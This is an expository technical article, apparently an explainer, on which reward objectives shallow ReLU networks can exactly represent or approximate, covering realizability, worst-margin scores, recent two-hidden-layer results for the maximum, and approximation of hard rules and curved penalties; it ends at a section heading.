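# What shallow networks can and cannot represent as reward models and policies

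## What it means to represent an objective

A neural network passes its input through successive layers of simple computing units to produce an output. A shallow network has only one or two such layers between input and output. Engineers use small shallow networks as reward models, which score outcomes or responses, and as policies, which choose actions. They also add these networks on top of much larger models. Many arguments in AI safety assume that the learned component could represent the objective its designers intend, and then concern whether the data or training will lead it to learn that objective. Whether a shallow network can represent the objective needs checking, and mathematicians have recently changed part of the answer.

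A 2023 conjecture held that some simple-looking functions, such as the largest of a list of numbers, need more and more layers as the list grows. A theorem by Brunck and colleagues, presented in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026), disproves this by showing that two hidden layers can exactly compute any continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces. The theorem does not guarantee that the number of units stays small. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that some functions need few units in a network with many layers but an enormous number in a network with few layers. Both results bear on what a small reward model can do, but interpreting them requires a clear definition of "represent".

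### ReLU networks and the counting of layers

The unit in these theorems is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise: σ(t) = max(0, t). A network with two hidden layers computes

f(x) = w₃ · σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

The innermost part of the formula, W₁x + b₁, is a list of weighted sums of the inputs, each with a constant added. σ then replaces every negative entry with zero. The second layer repeats both steps on the resulting list, and the output is one last weighted sum. Each application of σ is a hidden layer, and the length of the list it acts on is that layer's width. Training adjusts the weights and constants.

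The smaller of two numbers already fits into one hidden layer of width three, because

min(s, t) = σ(t) − σ(−t) − σ(t − s).

The first two terms add up to t, and the last subtracts the excess of t over s when there is any.

A ReLU is linear on each side of its kink, so a ReLU network always computes a continuous function with finitely many linear pieces, called a piecewise-linear function here. Arora and colleagues proved the converse, that every such function is the output of some ReLU network.

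Papers count layers differently. Arora and colleagues include the output layer, so their "2-layer" network has one hidden layer. The "two-layer" network in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) has two hidden layers of 64 units each. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), a "shallow" network has a single hidden layer. From here on, "depth" means the number of hidden layers, and "shallow" networks are those with one or two.

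### Reward models, policies and value functions

A reward model is a learned function r(x, y) that assigns a number to a response y to a prompt x, or to an action y in a situation x. The training data are usually comparisons, since, as Christiano and colleagues found, people compare two clips of behaviour more consistently than they score them. The standard link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use in this form:

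P(a person prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves it unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores. When we say that a reward learned from comparisons equals the true reward, we mean that the two differ at most by a constant for each prompt.

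A policy π(y | x) gives the probability of each action y in situation x. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response. For a simulated robot, the situation might be a vector of joint positions and speeds, and the action a vector of torques. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase its expected reward. When the reward comes from a learned model, engineers often subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, because strong optimisation can push the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

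The value function of a policy π gives the expected sum of rewards r(x₀, y₀) + γ r(x₁, y₁) + γ² r(x₂, y₂) + … starting from a situation x₀ = x, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and discounts later rewards. The reward concerns a single step, but the value also depends on how the environment responds and what the policy does next, so a network large enough to represent the reward may be too small to represent the value function. Many algorithms train a value network, called the critic, alongside the policy network, called the actor.

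### The worst-margin objective

Suppose that an outcome comes with n safety margins x₁, …, xₙ, each positive when the outcome meets the requirement and negative when it does not. For a delivery robot these could be the distance to the nearest person beyond the required minimum and the battery charge above the reserve. The worst-margin objective scores the outcome by its smallest margin:

r*(x) = min(x₁, …, xₙ).

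Under the worst-margin score, a large margin cannot offset a negative one. For example, margins of 9 and −1 have an average of 4 but a worst-margin score of −1.

Most of the theorems concern the maximum, but they carry over to the minimum because min(x) = −max(−x). Flipping the signs of the first-layer weights, the output weights and the output constant turns a network that computes the maximum into one that computes the minimum, and vice versa, with the same number of layers and the same widths. If the original network approximates the maximum on a bounded region R, the new one approximates the minimum on −R.

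Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that every piecewise-linear function of n inputs can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of n + 1 weighted sums. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) concludes that the number of hidden layers needed for the maximum of n + 1 numbers determines the number needed for all piecewise-linear functions of n inputs. Computing the worst of n + 1 margins therefore takes as many hidden layers as any piecewise-linear function of n inputs can require.

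### Realizability

Let F be the set of all functions that a model can compute as its parameters vary. Realizability is the assumption that the true reward r* belongs to F, so that some setting θ* of the parameters gives exactly r*(x, y) for every x and y. If r* is not in F, the model is misspecified. Papers tend to list realizability among the regularity conditions, next to bounds on the size of the inputs, but their proofs depend on it far more than this placement suggests.

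Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, offer a clear case. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training language models towards what people prefer. Li and colleagues ask how far a policy tuned on n sampled prompts falls short of the best policy over all prompts. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = average over prompts x of [ expected reward r(x, a) for a drawn from π − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ],

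where the Kullback–Leibler term, KL, measures how far π has moved from the reference policy. They take the true rewards on the sampled prompts as available, so the errors of a fitted reward model do not enter. Among all conceivable policies, the best one multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(x, a)) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

A fixed map φ turns each prompt x and response a into d numbers, the features. F is restricted to weighted sums of these features, r_θ(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩, and the policies have the matching form, with the weighted sum in the exponent. The realizability assumption is that the true reward is itself such a sum, for some θ* of bounded length, so the policy with parameter θ* maximises J. The gap between that policy and the learned one shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the features in the sampled prompts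 come to cover those of unseen prompts. If gradient ascent runs for T steps instead of reaching a stationary point, the bound gains a term of order T^(−1/4).

The role of the assumption is easiest to see in the gradient. For this family of policies, the gradient of J on the sampled prompts equals c(θ) − V(θ)θ. Here V(θ) is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, and c(θ) is the covariance of the features with the reward. If the reward is ⟨θ*, φ⟩, then c(θ) is V(θ)θ*, and the expression collapses to the identity that Li and colleagues use:

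gradient = V(θ)(θ* − θ).

A small enough ascent step therefore never moves θ away from θ*, and if V(θ) has full rank, ascent can stop only at θ*. If the true reward also contains a part that no weighted sum of the features can represent, the gradient gains another term, the covariance of the features with that part. This term changes as the policy changes. Ascent may still converge, but the true reward has no parameter for it to converge to, and the bound no longer measures the distance to the best policy.

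Simulations in 24 and 32 dimensions reproduced the predicted rate, but they could not test whether human preferences are linear in the features of a real language model. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their impact statement, warning that anyone who applies the guarantee to a safety-critical use without allowing for misspecification may underestimate alignment errors.

The worst-margin objective violates the assumption as soon as the features are the margins themselves. A weighted sum θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ that equals the smaller margin must be 0 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), which forces both weights to zero, and yet the smaller margin at (1, 1) is 1. Add |x₁ − x₂| as a third feature and the same objective becomes linear:

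min(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

### Four claims in the same words

Realizability is the strictest sense in which a network can represent an objective. Authors use similar wording for weaker claims, including approximation, which has two versions of quite different strength.

| Claim | What holds of the network f |
|---|---|
| Exact representation | f equals r* at every point of the domain |
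| Approximation on average | the error of f has a small mean under a stated distribution |
| Approximation at every point | the error of f is small everywhere in a stated region |
| Memorisation | f equals r* on each example in a finite set |
| Outcome of training | f is what a given algorithm returns from given data, usually with a low loss |

Two margins are enough to show the difference. Suppose each lies between −1 and 1, the true score is the smaller of the two, and the first is smaller in nearly every outcome that occurs. The network f(x) = x₁ does not use the second margin, yet it matches every label on any set of recorded outcomes with x₁ ≤ x₂. If outcomes with x₁ > x₂ occur once in a thousand draws, its mean error is at most 0.002, because no single error can exceed 2. Training can also produce this function. If a weighted sum plus a constant is fitted by least squares to the outcomes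 (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0.8) and (−0.5, 0.9), whose true scores are 0, 0.5 and −0.5, the unique solution is f(x) = x₁, with zero loss. But at (1, −1) this network outputs 1, the highest possible score, when the true score is −1, the lowest possible.

Three ReLUs compute min(x₁, x₂) exactly, so the underlying problem is not that the network is too small. In a larger class that contains both functions, both have zero loss on the three examples, so the examples don't favor either one.

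Approximation at every point rules out an error of that size, but it is still weaker than equality. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) recalls that one hidden layer of unlimited width can already approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. To see how approximation differs from equality, compare the objective min(x₁, x₂) with g(x) = min(x₁, x₂) + 0.01x₁. On the unit square, the two never differ by more than 0.01. Yet g scores the outcome (1, 0) at 0.01 and the outcome (0.005, 0.005) at about 0.005, while their true scores are 0 and 0.005, so an optimiser choosing between them by g picks the worse one. The loss is small, because if the error is at most ε everywhere on the region, the outcome that maximises g there is at most 2ε worse than the true best. A bound on the average error gives no such guarantee.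 Outside the region, however, the error can be much larger, and where x₁ is 1,000, g is off by 10. This is why Zimmermann requires equality for all real inputs.

In the simulated robot tasks used by Christiano and colleagues, the built-in rewards were second-degree polynomials of the input features. A ReLU network of any depth computes a function made of finitely many flat pieces, so their reward model could at best approximate these curved rewards. They note that a simpler method would have worked for these tasks, and that they chose a network to handle tasks with more complex rewards.

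Average accuracy proved insufficient in Atari games. When comparisons came only from the start of training, the policy later moved into situations unlike those in the data. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long volleys. The Atari reward model had four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a layer of 64 units, so shallowness does not explain the result.

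Exact representation gives no assurance about training either. The right parameters may exist and the algorithm may never arrive at them.

### Where shallow components occur

Whole policies and reward models are shallow mostly in continuous control, which is reinforcement learning for robot-like bodies with smoothly varying actions. The robotics reward model of Christiano and colleagues had two hidden layers of 64 leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Two ordinary ReLUs can reproduce one leaky ReLU, so the theory for ReLU networks applies to this model if we treat it as a ReLU network at most twice as wide.

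Current software still uses networks of this size. According to its *Policy Networks* documentation, the reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3 defaults to two hidden layers and a linear output layer for vector observations. The hidden layer widths depend on the training algorithm: 64 units per layer for PPO, A2C and DQN, 256 for SAC, and 400 followed by 300 for TD3 and DDPG. The activation function is a separate setting, which the documentation's PPO example explicitly sets to ReLU, so anyone applying a ReLU theorem to such a policy needs to check that setting first. For images, the library adds a convolutional network before these layers, so the policy as a whole is no longer shallow.

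Reward networks can be even smaller. In imitation, a library for learning rewards and policies from people, one convenience class defaults to a single hidden layer of 32 units for the reward itself. It adds a shaping term computed from a second network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The library's function for building such networks uses ReLUs by default.

To make a reward model, engineers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a score head, a small, shallow component that turns the model's internal features into one number. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest version, a weighted sum of the features with no hidden layer. The sum has 768 features for the small GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. This head has the same form as the linear class of Li and colleagues, but engineers often train the features along with the head, whereas the guarantee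 assumes that the features φ are fixed.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write the reward as r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)), where φ is a deep encoder and g is a thin head. The whole reward model is a deep network, so theorems about shallow networks apply to g as a function of φ, not to r as a function of the text. Two responses with the same features get the same score for any g. In the two-margin example, a linear head can represent the worst margin if the features include |x₁ − x₂|. If the only feature is the sum x₁ + x₂, a head of any depth gives (0, 0) and (1, −1) the same score, although their worst margins are 0 and −1.

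## Which objectives a shallow network can match exactly

A network with one hidden layer can exactly compute the smaller of two safety margins but not the smallest of three, however wide the layer is. Adding a second hidden layer makes this possible, though how many units that layer needs is still unknown.

### Why one hidden layer fails at three margins

A network with one hidden layer computes

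f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c.

Each unit bends the function where the unit's input, wᵢ·x + bᵢ, passes through zero. These points form a hyperplane, which is a straight line when there are two inputs and a plane when there are three. A hyperplane has no edge, but the maximum of three numbers changes slope along creases that stop.

Two units can share a hyperplane and cancel each other, as in σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, which has no crease at t = 0. A proof therefore has to add up the gradient changes from all the units on a hyperplane. Suppose the units on a hyperplane H receive αᵢ(w·x + b), where only the factor αᵢ varies between units. When x crosses H towards the side where w·x + b is positive, each unit changes the gradient of f by vᵢ|αᵢ|w, whatever the sign of αᵢ. The total change is the same vector all along H, except where another hyperplane crosses it. If this vector is zero,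 the units on H produce no crease; otherwise f has a crease along the whole of H.

With the third input held at 0, max(x₁, x₂, x₃) becomes max(x₁, x₂, 0). Its creases run from the origin along the positive half of the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and the negative half of each axis. Near (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 0) on the side of the diagonal where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) on the other side. Near (−1, −1), the function is constant. A network with one hidden layer cannot have a crease on only one half of the diagonal, so it cannot equal the maximum of three numbers.

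The contradiction arises in any small neighbourhood of the three-way tie, so limiting the inputs to a bounded range does not remove it. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proves the result for inputs between 0 and 1. Mukherjee and Basu had published the result in 2017, but Safran found that their argument overlooked units that cancel.

The condition on creases is also sufficient. If a piecewise-linear function's gradient changes by the same vector everywhere along each hyperplane that contains a crease, one ReLU per hyperplane can reproduce those changes. Subtracting these units leaves a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which a few more units can represent. The total shortfall σ(−x₁) + … + σ(−xₙ), which adds up the amounts by which the margins fall below zero, meets this condition for any n, and one hidden layer of n units computes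 it. A single layer can therefore handle any number of margins in an objective like this one, and the difficulty arises when one margin can make the others irrelevant.

Suppose the delivery robot has a third margin, for braking, in addition to those for distance and battery, and its score is the worst of the three. At (−1, −1, 0), moving 0.1 between the distance and battery margins, in either direction, lowers the score from −1 to −1.1. At (1, 1, 0), the same trade leaves the score at 0, because braking is the worst margin. A network with one hidden layer must bend by the same amount along x₁ = x₂ at both outcomes, so it either misses the drop in score at the first or wrongly changes the score at the second.

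### The tournament and the role of the maximum

With more layers the maximum is easy. The three-unit identity for the smaller of two numbers has a counterpart for the larger:

max(s, t) = σ(t) − σ(−t) + σ(s − t).

To find the maximum of more than two numbers, a network can take the maximum of each pair in the first hidden layer, then do the same with the results in each later layer until one number is left. A number without a partner passes through a layer unchanged as σ(t) − σ(−t). This takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers for n numbers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For ten inputs, the layers have 15, 8, 5 and 3 units, 31 in all. The same network computes the worst-margin score if the signs of its inputs and output are flipped.

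The maximum also settles how many layers other objectives need, because of Wang and Sun's decomposition of piecewise-linear functions into maxima. Networks for these maxima can run side by side, and the output layer adds and subtracts their results, so the whole needs no more hidden layers than one maximum does. In the other direction, max(0, x₁, …, xₙ) is itself a piecewise-linear function of n inputs, and

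max(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁) = xₙ₊₁ + max(0, x₁ − xₙ₊₁, …, xₙ − xₙ₊₁).

A network that computes the function of n inputs therefore gives one that computes the maximum of n + 1 numbers with the same number of hidden layers. Arora and colleagues had concluded that ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers are enough to represent every piecewise-linear function of n inputs.

The reduction preserves depth but can require a very wide network. If a function of n inputs uses p different linear formulas on its pieces, the best general bound on the number of maxima grows like p^(n+1), according to *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025). With ten formulas and five inputs, that is around a million maxima, each with its own subnetwork.

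### The conjecture and the five-input formula

Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2023 that the tournament is optimal, which would mean that the maximum of five numbers takes three hidden layers. Several teams then proved the conjecture, or something close to it, for restricted networks. Haase, Hertrich and Loho showed that networks with integer weights need ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert showed that networks whose weights are decimal fractions need at least ⌈log₃ n⌉. *Depth-Bounds for Neural Networks via the Braid Arrangement* (Grillo, Hertrich and Loho, 2025) covers networks that may bend only where two of the inputs tie. These networks need three hidden layers for five inputs, and the number of layers they need keeps growing with the number of inputs, though only like log log n.

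Without restrictions, nobody could prove that any function needs more than two hidden layers. Bakaev and colleagues then found a formula for five inputs that needs only two, and the proceedings of STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, include their paper. The formula is

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄),

with the terms

P₁ = max( max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄) ),

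P₂ = max( max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂), max(x₂, x₃) + max(x₂, x₄) ),

P₃ = max( max(2x₅, x₃ + x₄), max(x₃, x₁) + max(x₃, x₂) ),

P₄ = max( max(2x₅, x₃ + x₄), max(x₄, x₁) + max(x₄, x₂) ),

Q = max( 2x₅, max(x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄) ),

Rᵢⱼ = max( max(2x₅, xᵢ + xⱼ), max(x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄) ).

Each term is a maximum of sums of pairwise maxima. The first hidden layer computes the pairwise maxima, the second computes the maximum of their sums for each term, and the output layer combines the terms.

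The proof is by cases, according to which input is largest. If x₅ is the largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅. Five are added and four subtracted, so half the total is x₅. If x₁ is the largest, then P₁ = 2x₁ and the other terms cancel in pairs: P₂ = R₂₃, P₃ = R₁₃, P₄ = R₁₄ and Q = R₂₄. Half the total is therefore x₁. The cases where x₂, x₃ or x₄ is largest follow by symmetry. For example, the inputs (4, 0, 3, 2, 0) give positive terms 8, 5, 7, 6 and 5 and negative terms 7, 6, 5 and 5, and half the difference between their sums is 4.

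The formula violates two of the restrictions under which the conjecture was true. It divides by two, which integer weights do not allow, and it compares 2x₅ with x₁ + x₂, which creates creases away from the ties between inputs. The maximum has creases only at those ties, so the extra ones cancel in the sum. A network with two hidden layers cannot compute the maximum without such extra creases.

Bakaev and colleagues substituted the formula into itself, which reduced the number of hidden layers needed for n inputs to ⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1. With three hidden layers, their method handles up to 11 inputs, compared with 8 for the tournament.

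### Two hidden layers for any number of inputs

In July 2026, Rueß and colleagues reported in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* that a computer search had found exact two-layer representations of the maximum of n inputs for every n from 5 to 12. They fixed a family of two-layer building blocks, each the larger of two sums of pairwise maxima, and looked for a weighted combination that equals the maximum. Because the maximum does not depend on the order of its inputs, they averaged every block over all orderings and then checked equality only for sorted inputs x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. For sorted inputs, the maximum is xₙ and each pairwise maximum is the later of its two inputs, so the search becomes a finite system of linear equations. The nonlinear parts must cancel and the linear part must equal xₙ. They solved the system using exact fractions, so the solutions contain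 no rounding error.

Wang and Basu independently found two-layer formulas for the maximum of five to eight inputs and published them in August in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives an argument for six inputs that needs no computer. Rueß and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers always suffice, but thought a proof would probably require new ideas.

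In October, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved the general result in a preprint, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*. Hertrich had already helped to pose the conjecture and to refute it at five inputs, and the new result is its opposite extreme. The preprint contains two proofs, both of which translate the question into geometry.

In this translation, the maximum of the weighted sums p₁·x, …, pₖ·x corresponds to the smallest convex solid that contains the points p₁, …, pₖ. Adding two such functions corresponds to adding each point of one solid to each point of the other, and taking the larger of two functions corresponds to taking the convex hull of both solids. The maximum of three numbers corresponds to a triangle, the maximum of four to a tetrahedron, and the maximum of k to a simplex with k vertices. One hidden layer can add line segments to produce parallelograms and their higher-dimensional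 counterparts. A second layer can join such a base to a tip, forming a pyramid.

Cutting a convex solid into convex parts A and B adds no depth to the network, because the solid's function is the function of A plus that of B minus that of the cut face, and the output layer can compute this sum. It is therefore enough to build the simplex from pyramids over parallelepipeds, up to pieces of lower dimension. Those pieces correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which the induction has already covered.

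One of the two proofs enlarges the simplex by a factor of n and cuts it according to the signs of the coordinates. For n = 3, the enlarged triangle splits into three copies of the original triangle and three parallelograms. The parallelograms are sums of segments, so only the triangles matter. Brunck and colleagues then list pyramids, some counted positively and some negatively, that together cover each copy of the simplex (n − 1)! times, up to a common sign. The n copies together give n! times the desired function, so the last step is to divide by n!. Their other proof goes up one dimension at a time, using pyramids that make up every face of a simplex to construct pyramids that fill its interior.

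The manuscript proving the theorem is unreviewed, but Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, translated its combinatorial proof for the maximum into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Brunck and colleagues checked that the definitions and final statement mean what they should. The independent mechanical check is useful because language models also contributed to the mathematics, including central constructions in both proofs. The step from the maximum to all piecewise-linear functions relies on Wang and Sun's 2005 theorem.

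Brunck and colleagues also list two concurrent proofs, one by Zimmermann and one by Tallavarjula and Rastegar. They say both proofs use constructions similar to their own combinatorial one but analyse them differently. Zimmermann worked from a draft overview that three of the five had given him, so his proof is a second check of the result rather than a separate discovery. Tallavarjula and Rastegar's proof looks more independent, and other mathematicians already build on it. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, cites both teams for the theorem, and Cheng (2026), in *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima*, uses their results on integer weights. An error in the result for the maximum now seems unlikely, although such use does not replace peer review.

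### Weights that a computer can store

The theorem allows any fraction as a weight, but computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers. Each of these is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, so none can equal one third. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert show that if some prime q divides none of the weights' denominators, a network needs at least ⌈log_q n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly. Floating-point weights satisfy this condition for q = 3, so no network with two hidden layers and floating-point weights can equal the maximum of ten or more numbers, even if the computer carries out every operation without rounding. Myrisiotis describes an algorithm that takes any such network and returns an input for which its output is not the maximum.

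The results are more favourable for fewer than ten inputs. Cheng shows that two hidden layers with integer weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers, but no smaller positive multiple of it. Halving the output weights gives the maximum itself, and a computer can store the halved weights exactly. For seven inputs, the smallest multiple is either two or six, but Cheng does not determine which. If it is six, recovering the maximum requires dividing by three, so a network with floating-point weights cannot compute it exactly for seven or more inputs.

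For a reward model, the obstruction is mostly harmless. Two hidden layers with integer weights can always compute some positive multiple of the maximum, and Tallavarjula and Rastegar showed that the factor (n − 1)! is large enough. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which outcome scores higher, so a network that computes 6·min(x₁, …, x₇) ranks all outcomes correctly. The scaling does change the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent preference, and doubling the scores raises this to 88 per cent. Dividing the network's output by the constant corrects this up to rounding.

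The required precision also grows with the number of inputs, n. A two-hidden-layer network that computes the maximum exactly has to divide by every prime up to about √n, and Brunck and colleagues conclude that it needs roughly √n bits of precision. Their construction uses a number of bits polynomial in n. Formulas that rely on large terms cancelling are sensitive to small errors in the weights.

### The Caterpillar Net

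Applying the recursion of Brunck and colleagues gives a network whose second layer grows in width like 2 to the power of a multiple of N², where N is the number of inputs. Zimmermann replaced the recursion with a direct construction, the Caterpillar Net, in which the exponent grows only like N log N.

Its building block sets one input, the apex a, against a tree on all the others. The tree is a caterpillar, a path called the spine with leaves attached directly to it. If e is the last input on the spine, the block computes

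max{ xₐ, xₑ + sum over all edges of σ(x_parent − x_child) }.

With three inputs, the tree has a single edge from b to e, and the block max{xₐ, xₑ + σ(x_b − xₑ)} equals the maximum of the three inputs. With four inputs, a block can exceed the maximum. On the path b → c → e, with xₐ = 0, x_b = 1, x_c = 0 and xₑ = 1, the sum xₑ + σ(x_b − x_c) + σ(x_c − xₑ) is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, although the largest input is 1. Zimmermann averages the blocks with alternating signs over all orderings of the inputs and all caterpillars, so that the excesses cancel up to functions of lower-dimensional solids. This remainder is removed by simplified versions of the same blocks, in which each inner ReLU is kept, replaced by its input x_parent − x_child, or dropped.

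These choices explain the width formula. For N ≥ 3 the two hidden layers have widths

h₁ = N(N − 1)/2 + N + 1,

h₂ = 3^(N−2) · K − N(N − 1) + 2,

where K is the sum, for m from 2 to N − 1, of

(N choose m) · (m!/2) · (N − m) · m^(N−m−1).

The first layer compares every pair of inputs and passes on their values. K bounds the number of different caterpillars with m inputs on the spine. We get this bound by choosing those inputs, ordering them up to reversal, choosing the apex from the rest, and attaching each remaining leaf to one of the m places. Each of the N − 2 edges then has three versions, which gives the power of 3. The formula subtracts the N(N − 1) blocks that the first layer can already handle and adds two units to carry the remaining terms.

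For N = 5, the terms for m = 2, 3 and 4 are 120, 180 and 60, which sum to K = 360. This gives h₂ = 27 · 360 − 20 + 2 = 9,702. The table compares the formula with the tournament.

| Inputs | Tournament: hidden layers | Tournament: total units | Caterpillar Net: widths of its two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 and 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 11 and 314 |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 16 and 9,702 |
| 10 | 4 | 31 | 56 and about 1.25 trillion |

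Zimmermann found the construction through proof search in Lean with two AI coding tools. The Lean code covers both the equality with the maximum and the widths. The proof defines the output weights by averaging over all possible bases of a large space of functions, and Zimmermann notes that computing them is intractable for large N.

### How small could the second layer be?

The trillion is an upper bound for one construction, and existing evidence shows that such bounds can be much larger than necessary. The five-input formula of Bakaev and colleagues contains eleven different inner maxima. Its first layer has 21 units, with one ReLU for each inner maximum and ten more to carry the five inputs forward. Its second layer has 11 units, nine for the outer maxima and two for the linear remainder. The Caterpillar formula gives 9,702 units for the second layer, nearly 900 times as many.

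Lower bounds limit how far the first layer can shrink. Safran proved that a network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum of d numbers has width at least

⌊d²/8 − d/4 − 1/2⌋,

however large its weights may be. The proof treats the inputs as points and starts with a line between every two of them. After an adjustment that at most doubles the width, every first-layer unit depends on at least two inputs, and each unit deletes one line between two inputs on which it depends. If there are too few units, three inputs remain with all the lines between them intact. Every first-layer unit then also depends on some input outside this trio. Safran sets the outside inputs to very negative values of increasing size, chosen so that each first-layer unit stays permanently on or permanently off while the trio varies between 0 and 1. The first layer no longer bends anything, and what remains is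 a network with one hidden layer that computes the maximum of three numbers. That is impossible, as the argument about creases showed.

This bound gives 9 units for ten inputs and 1,224 for a hundred. Zimmermann cites a stronger result by Lu: for N ≥ 4, the first layer needs at least N(N − 1)/2 − ⌊4N/3⌋ units, which is 32 for ten inputs. The Caterpillar Net's first layer uses 56 units for ten inputs, but the ratio of its size to Lu's bound approaches one as N grows, so it is close to the smallest possible for large N.

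Safran's theorem also covers deeper networks. The width must be at least 0.1·d^(4/3) with three hidden layers and at least 0.1·d^(8/7) with four, so the required width falls quickly as layers are added. But the theorem covers three hidden layers only when the number of inputs d is at least 65,536. For a reward model with a dozen safety margins, the relevant results are those for two hidden layers.

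Zimmermann reports that no lower bound that grows with N is known for the second layer. At ten inputs, its true minimum could be a few dozen units or many billions. Myrisiotis adds that none of the three constructions for arbitrary n is known to have a total size, including the digits of its weights, that is polynomial in n. He can guarantee polynomial size if the number of layers may grow slowly, like log n / log log n. For a designer who wants the exact worst of ten margins today, the tournament is the easy choice, because it needs only 31 units and two more layers than the exact two-layer constructions. A network that only has to approximate the maximum can be much smaller than those constructions.

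### Jumps and curves

A ReLU network of any depth cannot exactly match an objective that is not continuous and piecewise-linear. A hard prohibition, for example, is discontinuous. Suppose an outcome scores 1 when its margin x is at least 0 and −10 when x is negative. A continuous function that scores permitted outcomes near the boundary close to 1 must also score slight violations close to 1. Any continuous function therefore has a worst-case error near the boundary of at least 5.5, half the size of the jump. Adding layers or units cannot bring the error below 5.5, so a ReLU network cannot closely approximate the prohibition at every point either.

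A network can squeeze the jump into a narrow ramp. With two ReLUs,

f(x) = −10 + 1,100·[σ(x + 0.01) − σ(x)]

is correct except where x lies between −0.01 and 0. Inside this band, a violation with margin −0.001 scores −0.1 instead of −10. An optimiser looking for outcomes just past the limit would find them there. Moving the ramp to the permitted side avoids this:

g(x) = −10 + 1,100·[σ(x) − σ(x − 0.01)]

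gives every violation the full −10, and the errors now fall on permitted outcomes with a margin below 0.01, which score too low. Both networks have the same worst-case error, but only g never overrates a forbidden outcome. Its steepness, 1,100 units of score per unit of margin, is the price of the narrow band.

A ReLU network can match a hard rule exactly if the inputs cannot come arbitrarily close to the rule's boundary. For example, if x counts collisions, it takes only the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a network with one hidden layer can compute 1 − 11·[σ(x) − σ(x − 1)], which is 1 for no collisions and −10 for any positive number. No ReLU network can exactly match a hard rule about a distance, because distances can be arbitrarily close to the boundary on either side.

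A shallow network can only approximate curved objectives, such as the quadratic rewards in Christiano and colleagues' simulated tasks. Suppose a robot's penalty for effort x is x². On the interval from 0 to 1, ten straight pieces of equal length approximate x² with an error of at most 0.00125, and doubling the number of pieces divides the error by four.

Outside the interval, the approximation error grows without limit. The last of the ten pieces has slope 1.9, so if the network continues along it, an effort of 10 incurs a penalty of about 18 instead of 100. The output of any ReLU network, whatever its depth, eventually grows at most in proportion to its input, so a quadratic penalty outgrows it. An optimiser that can reach efforts far above those in the training data will therefore incur a much smaller penalty than the designers intended.

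## How much width extra layers save in approximation

Designers rarely need a reward model to match their objective exactly, and if they accept a small error, a single hidden layer is enough in principle. The universal approximation theorem, which several mathematicians proved in different versions around 1989, guarantees that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance ε > 0, a wide enough network with one hidden layer stays within ε of the function at every point, but it gives no upper bound on the width needed.

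A network with one hidden layer needs only modest width to approximate a function of a single input. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) shows that a number of ReLUs proportional to RL/ε is enough to achieve error ε, where L is the function's Lipschitz constant (the steepest rate at which it changes) and the function is constant for inputs outside [−R, R]. With d inputs, the required width can grow exponentially in d. A second hidden layer sometimes avoids this growth, but how much it helps depends on the objective.

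### What counts as a depth separation

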